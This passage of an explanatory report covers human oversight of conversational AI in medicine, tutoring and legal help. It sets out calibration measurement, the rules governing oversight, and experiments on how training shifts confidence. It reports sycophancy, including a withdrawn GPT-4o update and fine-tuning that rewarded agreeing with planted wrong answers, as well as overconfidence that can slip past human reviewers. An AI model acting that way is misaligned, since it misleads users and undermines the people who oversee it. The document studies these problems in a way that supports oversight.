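# Human oversight of deployed conversational AI in high-stakes use: auditing calibration and catching errors

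## Calibration, adapted dialogue policies and the reviewer's task

Human oversight of conversational AI means having people watch, approve, correct or later inspect what an AI system tells its users. The systems discussed here run on large language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time, and organisations now offer them to patients, school pupils and people with legal problems. A wrong answer in these settings can harm someone's health or lose them money or a legal right, so hospitals, schools and courts often deploy a system only if a person oversees it. Whether this oversight protects anyone depends partly on how well the system's signals of certainty match how often it is right, since those signals may determine which answers a person checks. It also depends on whether that person notices the mistakes.

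### Adapted dialogue policies

Companies rarely train general-purpose models for one clinic or court, so someone adapts them afterwards. An adapted dialogue policy is a conversational model whose behaviour has been changed for a particular use, through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), training on feedback, written instructions, stored user data or later updates. In machine learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing the next action based on the situation so far. In a dialogue, the situation is the conversation and the action is the next message.

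In health care, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat before an urgent-care appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that its builders did no medical fine-tuning for the study. They gave a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separate instructions for five phases of the interview, and revised them using clinicians' feedback and practice dialogues with simulated patients. In tutoring, Google fine-tuned a model, LearnLM, on the practice of teaching. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, then added instructions that made it ask questions to lead pupils aged 13 to 15 to their own mistakes in mathematics. In legal help, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate,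 the court procedure for settling a dead person's estate. According to the Alaska Court System's page *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it draws only on the court's web pages and links to them in each answer.

All of these systems change after launch. An operator can retrain the model on new examples or users' ratings. Changing its instructions is easier. When test users of AVA complained about its condolences, its makers removed them, as NBC News (2026) reported in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*. The provider may also withdraw the base model. AVA's developer told NBC News that he expected to update prompts or models as new ones came out and old ones were retired, and Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models. Changing the base model can have a large effect on accuracy. *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, from the Cyberjustice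 Laboratory, reports that Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, was 70% accurate in trials with GPT-3.5 and 90% accurate with GPT-4.

Stored user data changes the policy less visibly. LearnLM's prompt held nothing about earlier sessions, and one tutor regretted that it could not greet a returning pupil. If that memory is added, two pupils who type the same question may receive different answers, and a test with an empty history would have shown neither. Finally, the users may change while the software does not. Brodeur and colleagues admitted only established adult patients of one Boston practice, with English as their recorded primary language and a single complaint, and excluded known pregnancy and mental-health complaints. A clinic that opened the same system to everyone would need to gather new evidence, even if it left every instruction unchanged.

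### Where a confidence figure comes from

Confidence here means the estimated probability that an answer is right, whether the system states it or software computes it from the system's internals. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sort the usual methods for estimating confidence into three families, based on what they use: the model's internal probabilities, a percentage the model states, or agreement among repeated answers.

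A language model assigns a probability to every word or fragment it produces, given all the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, therefore use a version that corrects for length:

$$c=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right)$$

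where *n* is the number of fragments and *p* the probability of each one given what precedes it. For three fragments with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the corrected confidence, its cube root, about 0.71. This is a probability of wording, though, and a true statement that one could phrase in a dozen ways may score low in each of them. A variant avoids part of the problem: the software shows the model its own answer, has it choose between "true" and "false", and reads off the probability of "true".

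Many commercial services hide these numbers from their customers. A customer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question, say, 20 times and count how many answers match the one being tested. If 14 match, confidence is 0.70. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the idea behind the second method, that a confident model should give stable answers, but cautions that a stable answer may still be wrong.

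The three sources can give different levels of confidence for the same answer, and researchers disagree about which to prefer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison that favours stated percentages, another that favours word probabilities for less common questions and a third that favours agreement among samples. Its own experiments show that the ranking can reverse depending on how one measures it. Users usually see none of the three. They see hedges, refusals and a tone of voice, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count as a separate confidence signal. A claim that a chatbot is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless one knows which signal was measured.

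### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), whose *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives a standard statement of it, put it this way: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, for every confidence level *p*,

$$P(\text{answer is right}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

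Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Checking it requires each answer to have a confidence figure and a label, which is a reviewer's verdict that the answer was right or wrong.

With those in hand, one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The result is a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated system lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence (the system is right less often than its figures imply), and points above it mean underconfidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

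$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. This average doesn't show that all of the calibration error is in the answers that sound most certain, which a user is least likely to question. Guo and colleagues suggest that in high-risk uses one may prefer to look at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

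ECE has other weaknesses for anyone tracking it over time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the 60%-confidence answers in the example were right instead, ECE would be 0.10 with two bins. With all 200 answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and ECE would be zero. Small samples also push ECE up. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten answers at 80% confidence, the number of right answers will differ from eight by about one on average. ECE counts misses in either direction as error, so that bin alone will typically show a gap of about 0.10. A system can also have a low ECE without being useful. One that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the wrong 30%.

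Calibration can also worsen while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system is right on 80% of its answers and states 80% confidence for each. After an update, it is still right on 80% but states 95% confidence. Its ECE has risen from zero to 0.15, but a dashboard that tracks only accuracy shows no change. Over 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong both before and after the update, but a user who trusts the new confidence figure expects only 50 errors. If the operator sends every answer below 90% confidence to a person for review, the update also cuts the number reviewed from 1,000 to none.

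### Drift within a conversation and drift over weeks

Calibration drift is a change in the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and it can happen on two timescales.

A system may be well calibrated in its first answer and badly calibrated by its sixth in the same conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore compute ECE separately for each turn. ECE@T applies the formula above only to the answers that systems gave at turn *T*, across many conversations. They are concerned with users who push back, because the models they tested tended to become more overconfident afterwards. Rising confidence can be appropriate, however. Zhang, Yang and colleagues have models guess a city from clues given one at a time: it is in Asia, inland, tropical, and in the south-east of the continent. Confidence in "Bogor, Indonesia" should be low after the first clue and higher after the fourth, because the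 clues have ruled out other cities. Drift occurs when confidence rises but accuracy does not rise with it, or the reverse.

Drift over weeks is a change between one period of use and another, for the same kind of question at the same point in a conversation. It has the causes described above, from a new base model to a new group of users. In pooled figures, it is easy to confuse with drift within a conversation. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 2 percentage points in opening answers and by 12 points at the sixth turn, and sixth-turn answers make up a tenth of the total, the pooled excess is 3 points. If users then start having longer conversations, so that sixth-turn answers make up three tenths, the pooled excess rises to 5 points even though the system behaves exactly as before at every turn. To find out whether last week's update did harm, an operator has to compare answers from the same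 turn before and after the update.

### Four ways to put a person in charge

"A human oversees it" can describe quite different arrangements, which vary in what the person sees, when they see it, and how much of the damage is still reversible by then.

| Form of oversight | What the person sees, and when | What is still reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-send review | Each draft message, before the user sees it | The whole message: the user never reads a rejected draft |
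| Live supervision with takeover | The conversation as it unfolds, at the same time as the user | The rest of the conversation; a correction can follow within minutes |
| Escalation | Only conversations that trigger a rule or a confidence threshold, from that moment on | The triggering answer, if the system holds it back; earlier messages have gone out |
| After-the-fact audit | A sample of finished conversations, days or weeks later | Usually nothing for that user; the system's behaviour towards later ones |

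The tutoring trial used the simplest form of pre-send review. A tutor read each message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it, which kept the tutor occupied for the whole conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a variant in which the physician reviews after the conversation. A version of AMIE takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice, and a second AI component checks each of its messages for such advice. AMIE then drafts a case note and a message to the patient, and a physician later edits and authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation instead. The physician therefore reviews the advice before the patient receives it, but the interview questions reach the patient after only a software check.

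Brodeur and colleagues had a physician supervise each chat live over a shared screen. The physician was instructed to interrupt if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused marked distress, if the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The physician corrected lesser errors in a conversation right after the chat, when the patient had already read them but had had little time to act on them.

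Escalation is the form of oversight that depends most on calibration. In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Escalating only the cases below a confidence threshold saves the most labour, but reviewers never see the mistakes that the system makes with high confidence.

When a service answers at any hour with nobody watching, oversight depends on auditing its answers afterwards. The Alaska court keeps transcripts of AVA's conversations and says that it may bring in outside organisations to audit the answers. It also tests AVA with a fixed list of questions. The list began with 91, but running them and having people evaluate the answers took too long. The shortened list has 15 questions according to the notes to the *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026),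 and 16 according to NBC News. With 15 questions, one wrong answer moves the score by almost 7 percentage points, so the list can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a slow decline. It can measure calibration only if someone records a confidence figure beside each answer.

### Measuring the reviewer

A reviewer is a person who checks a system's answers, before or after the user sees them. Reviewers can miss wrong answers or flag right ones as wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers the reviewer flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of right answers the reviewer flags. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the reviewer flags 15 of those and 8 of the 80 right ones, the catch rate is 75% and the false-flag rate is 10%. Both rates are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones.

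The catch rate is hard to measure in live use because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. In the tutoring trial, for example, the tutors later went back over the drafts they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors, but this check could not have found mistakes in the drafts they had approved. Researchers get around this problem by planting known errors in the material and counting how many the reviewers flag.

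A low catch rate is usually attributed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but reviewers may also check carefully and lack the knowledge to see the mistake, or run out of time. Telling these causes apart requires comparing how similar reviewers perform with and without the machine's suggestion. Calibration also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. If reviewers behave as users do, an overconfident system will draw their attention away from its mistakes.

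### Why a conversation is hard to check

A network that reads a scan gives one diagnosis and one confidence score, and a later test can often show whether the diagnosis was right. A conversation is harder to check because a single message may make six claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is only about 74%. Claims also depend on earlier ones, so a reviewer who reads only the eighth message may find it sensible and miss that it relies on a symptom the system misinterpreted in the third.

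Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to mark as wrong. Vedadi and colleagues print a case note, drafted by their system for a simulated patient, that didn't mention that the next steps might require hospital care. Under the study's rating scheme, this fell short of the expected standard. Legal help has the same problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that developers should test whether a public self-help tool prevents foreseeable mistakes such as missing a deadline or filing in the wrong forum. An answer about contesting a will could be correct in every sentence but omit the deadline, and a reader without a lawyer may treat it as the best guidance available.

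Often there is also no agreed right answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard this as the main unsolved problem in calibrating open-ended text, because "confidence" and "correct" no longer have a clear meaning when many different replies are acceptable. When tutors changed LearnLM's drafts, they mostly adjusted the pace or tone, for instance because a pupil was tired of being questioned. Another good tutor might have left the same draft unchanged. Counting such edits as errors would make the system look less accurate than it is, but ignoring them would discard much of what the reviewer was there to contribute.

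Even where a right answer exists, it may come late. Brodeur and colleagues established their patients' final diagnoses from medical records eight weeks after the visit. A clinic that relies on such labels will learn what effect an update had only about two months later.

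## What laws and professional rules ask of human overseers

A general AI law, the rules of a profession or medical device regulation may require a person to be in charge of a conversational system, depending on who uses the system and for what. The most detailed of these rules are European, but most of those do not apply yet.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The oversight duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a hospital, school or agency, which uses it. The most relevant provisions are Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on deployers and Article 72 on monitoring after release.

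Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse any output, and able to halt the system with a stop button or similar control.

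A nurse who oversees a hospital's high-risk triage chatbot should know, for instance, if it handles vague descriptions of symptoms badly, and should be able to overrule its urgency rating or take it offline. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require the nurse to read every conversation, or any fixed share of them. It requires a set number of human checks only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately. Under Article 15, a provider must declare its system's accuracy but need not report its calibration, and no article sets the share of errors an overseer must catch.

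Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it may organise their work as it likes. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow those instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That would be long enough for a clinic to check answers against final diagnoses that it learns after eight weeks, as in the Boston study of AMIE, but a deployer that deletes its logs after six months cannot compare this year's answers with last year's. The article also does not require the logs to include a confidence figure for each answer.

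Calibration drift would most naturally come under Article 72. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. According to *Recital 155*, one reason for this duty is the risk from systems that continue to learn after release. The article does not specify what a provider must measure, how often, or how large a change should cause concern. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan, which may settle some of these questions.

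### Which conversational tools count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Many medical devices are in this group. The second is to have an intended use that appears in Annex III, a closed list that includes parts of education, public services and the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read that list. They state that a provider cannot take a system off the list simply by requiring a person to be involved. Human involvement can matter only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, for instance preparatory. The guidelines are not binding, and the version the Commission published for consultation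 in May was not final.

The health and social care examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. This chatbot is high-risk even though it makes no diagnosis. A chatbot that answers a benefit official's legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies for care is also high-risk. If it only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, and the official reviews them, the provider can claim an exemption. A diagnostic system like AMIE would more likely count as high-risk through the medical device route.

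In education, whether a system is high-risk depends on whether its output affects decisions about a pupil. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page treats a personalised learning assistant as high-risk if a teacher uses its reports to decide end-of-term grades. It excludes language apps that pupils choose to use themselves, learning companions for pupils with dyslexia or autism that play no part in grading, and university chatbots that explain how to apply. A mathematics tutor like LearnLM would probably be excluded too, as long as nobody used its conversations for grading or placement. Article 14's oversight requirements would then not apply, even if the tutor taught a false rule to thousands of pupils.

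Almost all legal help falls outside the high-risk category. A tool that helps a judge interpret the law or apply it to a case is high-risk, but the European Commission's draft excludes tools for the parties and their lawyers. It also excludes chatbots on court websites that explain procedures, deadlines and available remedies, because they do not help a judge decide anything. Alaska's probate assistant closely fits this description. A chatbot that causes someone to miss a deadline may still do as much harm as a high-risk tool.

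The main duty that still applies to these excluded tools is disclosure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, users must be told they are dealing with an AI system. *Label Me This* (2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, notes that a label shows how content was made but not whether it is true.

### When the European duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. Legislators postponed the rules partly because technical standards were missing. These standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into requirements a company can test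 against. As of October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* implementation timeline.

According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though the terms are stricter for systems that public authorities use. The meaning of "significantly" therefore matters when a provider adapts a system's dialogue policy. The provider might regard a few new lines of instructions as routine maintenance, even if they made the system less accurate.

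### Therapy in Illinois and medical devices in the United States

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025 and covers therapy and psychotherapy, is much more specific about what a person must do. A licensed professional, such as a psychologist or clinical social worker, may use AI for administration and for support tasks such as keeping notes, but remains fully responsible for every output. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing. AI may generate a treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation only if the professional reviews and approves it.

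The Act bans AI from any direct therapeutic communication with clients, including reassurance or empathy in response to distress, even if a therapist watches the chat live. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy are exempt, so a general chatbot that a distressed person consults may fall outside the law, depending on how its maker presents it. The Illinois General Assembly also did not define "review and approval", so on the face of the text, a professional could approve a plan after reading it for ten seconds, without checking it against the full case notes.

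At the federal level, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is still asking questions about generative AI. It released a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Its 26 questions include how to assess risk, test a device before sale and monitor it afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether existing law would permit its ideas.

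Even so, the paper shows where the agency may be heading. One part of its risk scale runs from giving information to acting without supervision, such as by prescribing medication, which Utah is already exploring in a prescription-renewal pilot. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty about benefits and risks before a device goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards. This would protect patients only if the monitoring can detect a decline, and the agency has not yet settled on a measure. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper also suggests that tools for patients may need stronger controls than tools for clinicians, because people without medical training are worse at recognising errors.

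Many generative AI tools may never come under FDA regulation. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive thinks most of those on the market are "dancing around" the area the agency regulates, with companies choosing functions that do not make their product a medical device.

### What lawyers and schools must check

In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association, the main national body of US lawyers, explains how existing professional duties apply to generative AI. These duties include competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision of staff. Under the opinion, lawyers may breach the duty of competence if they rely on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification, and they must check citations and legal arguments before giving them to a court. Courts have since dealt with many filings that contain invented citations. The opinion is advisory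 because each state sets and enforces its own rules for lawyers.

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if they first tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the documents and found them accurate. This comes closer to requiring a measurement than anything in the European or Illinois texts, although the opinion gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. Ten correct summaries would be weak evidence, because a tool that gets 10% of summaries wrong has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The opinion also does not protect people who ask a chatbot for legal help, such as how to contest a will, without a lawyer to check the answer.

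Schools have even less guidance. In England, the Department for Education's policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2025) warns staff that the tools can produce unreliable information and leaves checking the content to their professional judgement. The person who produces a document and their school remain responsible for the finished version. The department's separate product safety expectations include logging and alerts about harmful content, which would not reveal a wrong explanation of fractions. In the United States, the federal Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023) recommended keeping "humans in the loop" but did not make it a legal duty. Neither country's guidance requires teachers to read a chatbot's messages before pupils do, so the tutors in the LearnLM trial went far beyond it.

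| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When | Catch rate or calibration measure required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people whom the deployer assigns | The operation and output of a high-risk system | During use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The provider | Data on the system's performance and compliance | Throughout the system's lifetime | No; guidance due by September 2027 |
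| Illinois therapy law | A licensed professional | AI-generated treatment plans and recommendations | The text sets no time, but approval is a condition of use | No |
| FDA discussion paper | Nobody yet: the paper creates no duty | Possibly performance after release | Under discussion | No |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer | Output that the lawyer relies on, including citations | Before relying on it or filing it | No; an example suggests testing the tool on a sample |
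| English school guidance | School staff | Content that they produce with AI | Before using it | No |

### The dispute over requiring a reviewer

Supporters of these rules want someone qualified and accountable between the system and the person it affects. When Illinois passed its law, the head of the state's licensing department argued that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", MeriTalk SLG reported. A professional can know things about a client that the software never received, and can lose their licence. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the hope is to combine the efficiency of AI with human judgement and knowledge of context.

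Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made the best-known argument against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and by shifting blame from the agencies and companies that chose an algorithm to the official who failed to correct it.

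*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026, BMJ Future Health) makes a similar case about medicine. In its example, a doctor examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document and defend the decision, and faces liability if the tool was right. The doctor is formally free to disagree, as Article 14 demands, but has strong reasons not to. The paper calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the mistakes of complex AI systems.

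AHRQ warns that people monitor automated systems less carefully when those systems rarely fail, so a more accurate chatbot may get a less attentive reviewer. Employers also introduce these tools to save time, and a doctor who checked every draft thoroughly might save none. A later section describes experiments that measure how many errors reviewers miss.

Supporters can reply that the critics attack a simpler rule than the one in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 directs human oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, and the Act also requires training for overseers and monitoring by the provider. It explicitly acknowledges automation bias. An imperfect reviewer is still worth having. If a system gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and the reviewer catches 60, 40 reach users instead of 100.

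But naming automation bias may not do much to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find the duty hard to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. An inspector can check whether a manual warns about automation bias much more easily than whether an overworked nurse kept the warning in mind. The hospital, rather than the provider, decides how many chats the nurse must watch.

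Green's second conclusion also implies that if the hospital would have rejected the system without a reviewer, the reviewed system should be compared with the service it replaced. If the staff gave only 30 wrong answers in 1,000 on their own and the reviewed system gives 40, patients are worse off, even though the reviewer caught most of the system's mistakes.

He proposes what he calls institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. This approach can be combined with individual review, whose supporters may object that institutional approval is slow and does not help a patient who receives a dangerous message. A hospital could keep its reviewer and still have to plant errors to show what share the reviewer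 catches. None of the rules in the table requires such a test.

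## Experiments on how adaptation and long conversation change calibration

None of the rules above requires operators to measure calibration again after adapting a model, or to measure it beyond the first answer in a conversation. Experiments since 2023 suggest that adaptation and longer conversations can both change calibration a great deal, though nearly all of them tested models on exam questions, trivia and puzzles rather than with real users.

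### Why preference training can raise confidence alone

A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The developers then adjust the base model until its answers score well with the reward model.

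In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of preference-trained models to training that concentrates probability on one answer. Suppose that on each of 100 similar questions a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that the likelier answer is right 60 times. If the reward model always scores the likelier answer higher, training may push its probability to 99%. The model still gives the same answers and is right 60 times, but its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 39 percentage points.

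Reward models can also favour confident wording directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on the same answer with either a high or a low confidence score attached, and every model gave the high-confidence version a higher reward. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The human raters did not favour emphatic phrases, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%), but they did dislike hedges. That dislike may be enough to train a health chatbot to stop adding that a symptom could have another cause.

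In the best-known early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but that training it to be an assistant weakened the match. Outsiders could not study the training stages separately to find out which one was responsible.

### Base and adapted versions of the same model

Some developers publish both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, which allows a closer comparison. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six such models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran the base version of each model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned version with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned version in the chat format that users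 normally see.

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.06 to 0.19. The chat format added nearly 0.03 more. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers computed ECE over all four answer options, not just the chosen one, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of other studies. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

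They then investigated why the chat format worsens calibration. They showed each model a question and an answer, with the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn, depending on how they elicited the rating. An operator can use this without retraining the model by resubmitting each answer as if the user had proposed it and recording that confidence instead. But the gain may be small, since moving the answer changed Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence by only 1.5 points.

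Not every adaptation does this much harm. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to damage the calibration of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. This imitates an extreme form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for sycophancy in April 2025. Despite the paper's title, ECE rose only from 9.7 to 10.3 points on 1,000 exam questions, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers gave an ECE of 9.9.

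This result is weak evidence of safety because the model had resisted the planted answers before training began, the training was short, and no exam question included a user's wrong opinion for the model to agree with. Sahoo also found that a statistical correction, fitted on 200 labelled questions, cut the sycophantic model's ECE from 10.7 to 4.2 points on the remaining 800. An operator with a few hundred labels could try the same correction if later questions resemble the labelled ones.

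### Reinforcement learning on right answers

Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems that software can mark, and reward only correct results. This does not encourage a model to keep any probability on alternatives. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and training made the better attempts more likely. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

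Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 31.1 to 24.8 points. But when Ma and colleagues counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the error rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. Under their printed formula, this second figure is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, so they must have calculated it differently. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

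The figures above use word probabilities. When the model instead stated its confidence as a percentage, both kinds of error fell during training because accuracy rose, but the percentages became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before training, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 61% of the time. After training, this fell to about 53%, where chance would give 50%. A clinic that used the percentages from the trained model to choose which answers a nurse should check would be choosing almost at random.

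One remedy is to reward honest confidence as well as correctness. In RLCR, a 2025 method, the model states a confidence, and its reward shrinks by the squared gap between that figure and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if it states 70%, but 0.27 if it states 95%, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward. When Ma and colleagues ran RLCR themselves, average ECE was 13.9 points, compared with 37.2 for the model that also stated its confidence but was trained on correctness alone. However, the RLCR model was less accurate on the 2024 AIME problems, at 32.8% compared with 40.0% for the other model.

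They explain this trade-off with a proof. If a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher when it is right, then the adjustment that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The answer's reward depends on whether it is correct. The reward for the stated confidence is higher the closer that confidence is to a blend of whether this attempt was right and the share of the eight attempts that were right. With DCPO, average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary training, and ECE was 12.8 points. The comparison covers one small model, and the inventors of the winning method ran it.

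Two papers from autumn 2026 extend this idea. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written percentage with a separate numerical output that training can adjust directly, and reports better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model on the gap between its forecast of success and the actual result, and reports gains on both single questions and a multi-turn personal-assistant task.

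All of these methods need each training answer to be graded. Software can do this for equations, but not reliably for advice on contesting a will. The maker of a legal chatbot would have to pay lawyers to grade thousands of answers or train on a substitute such as users' ratings, which would bring back the bias against hedging.

### When a user pushes back

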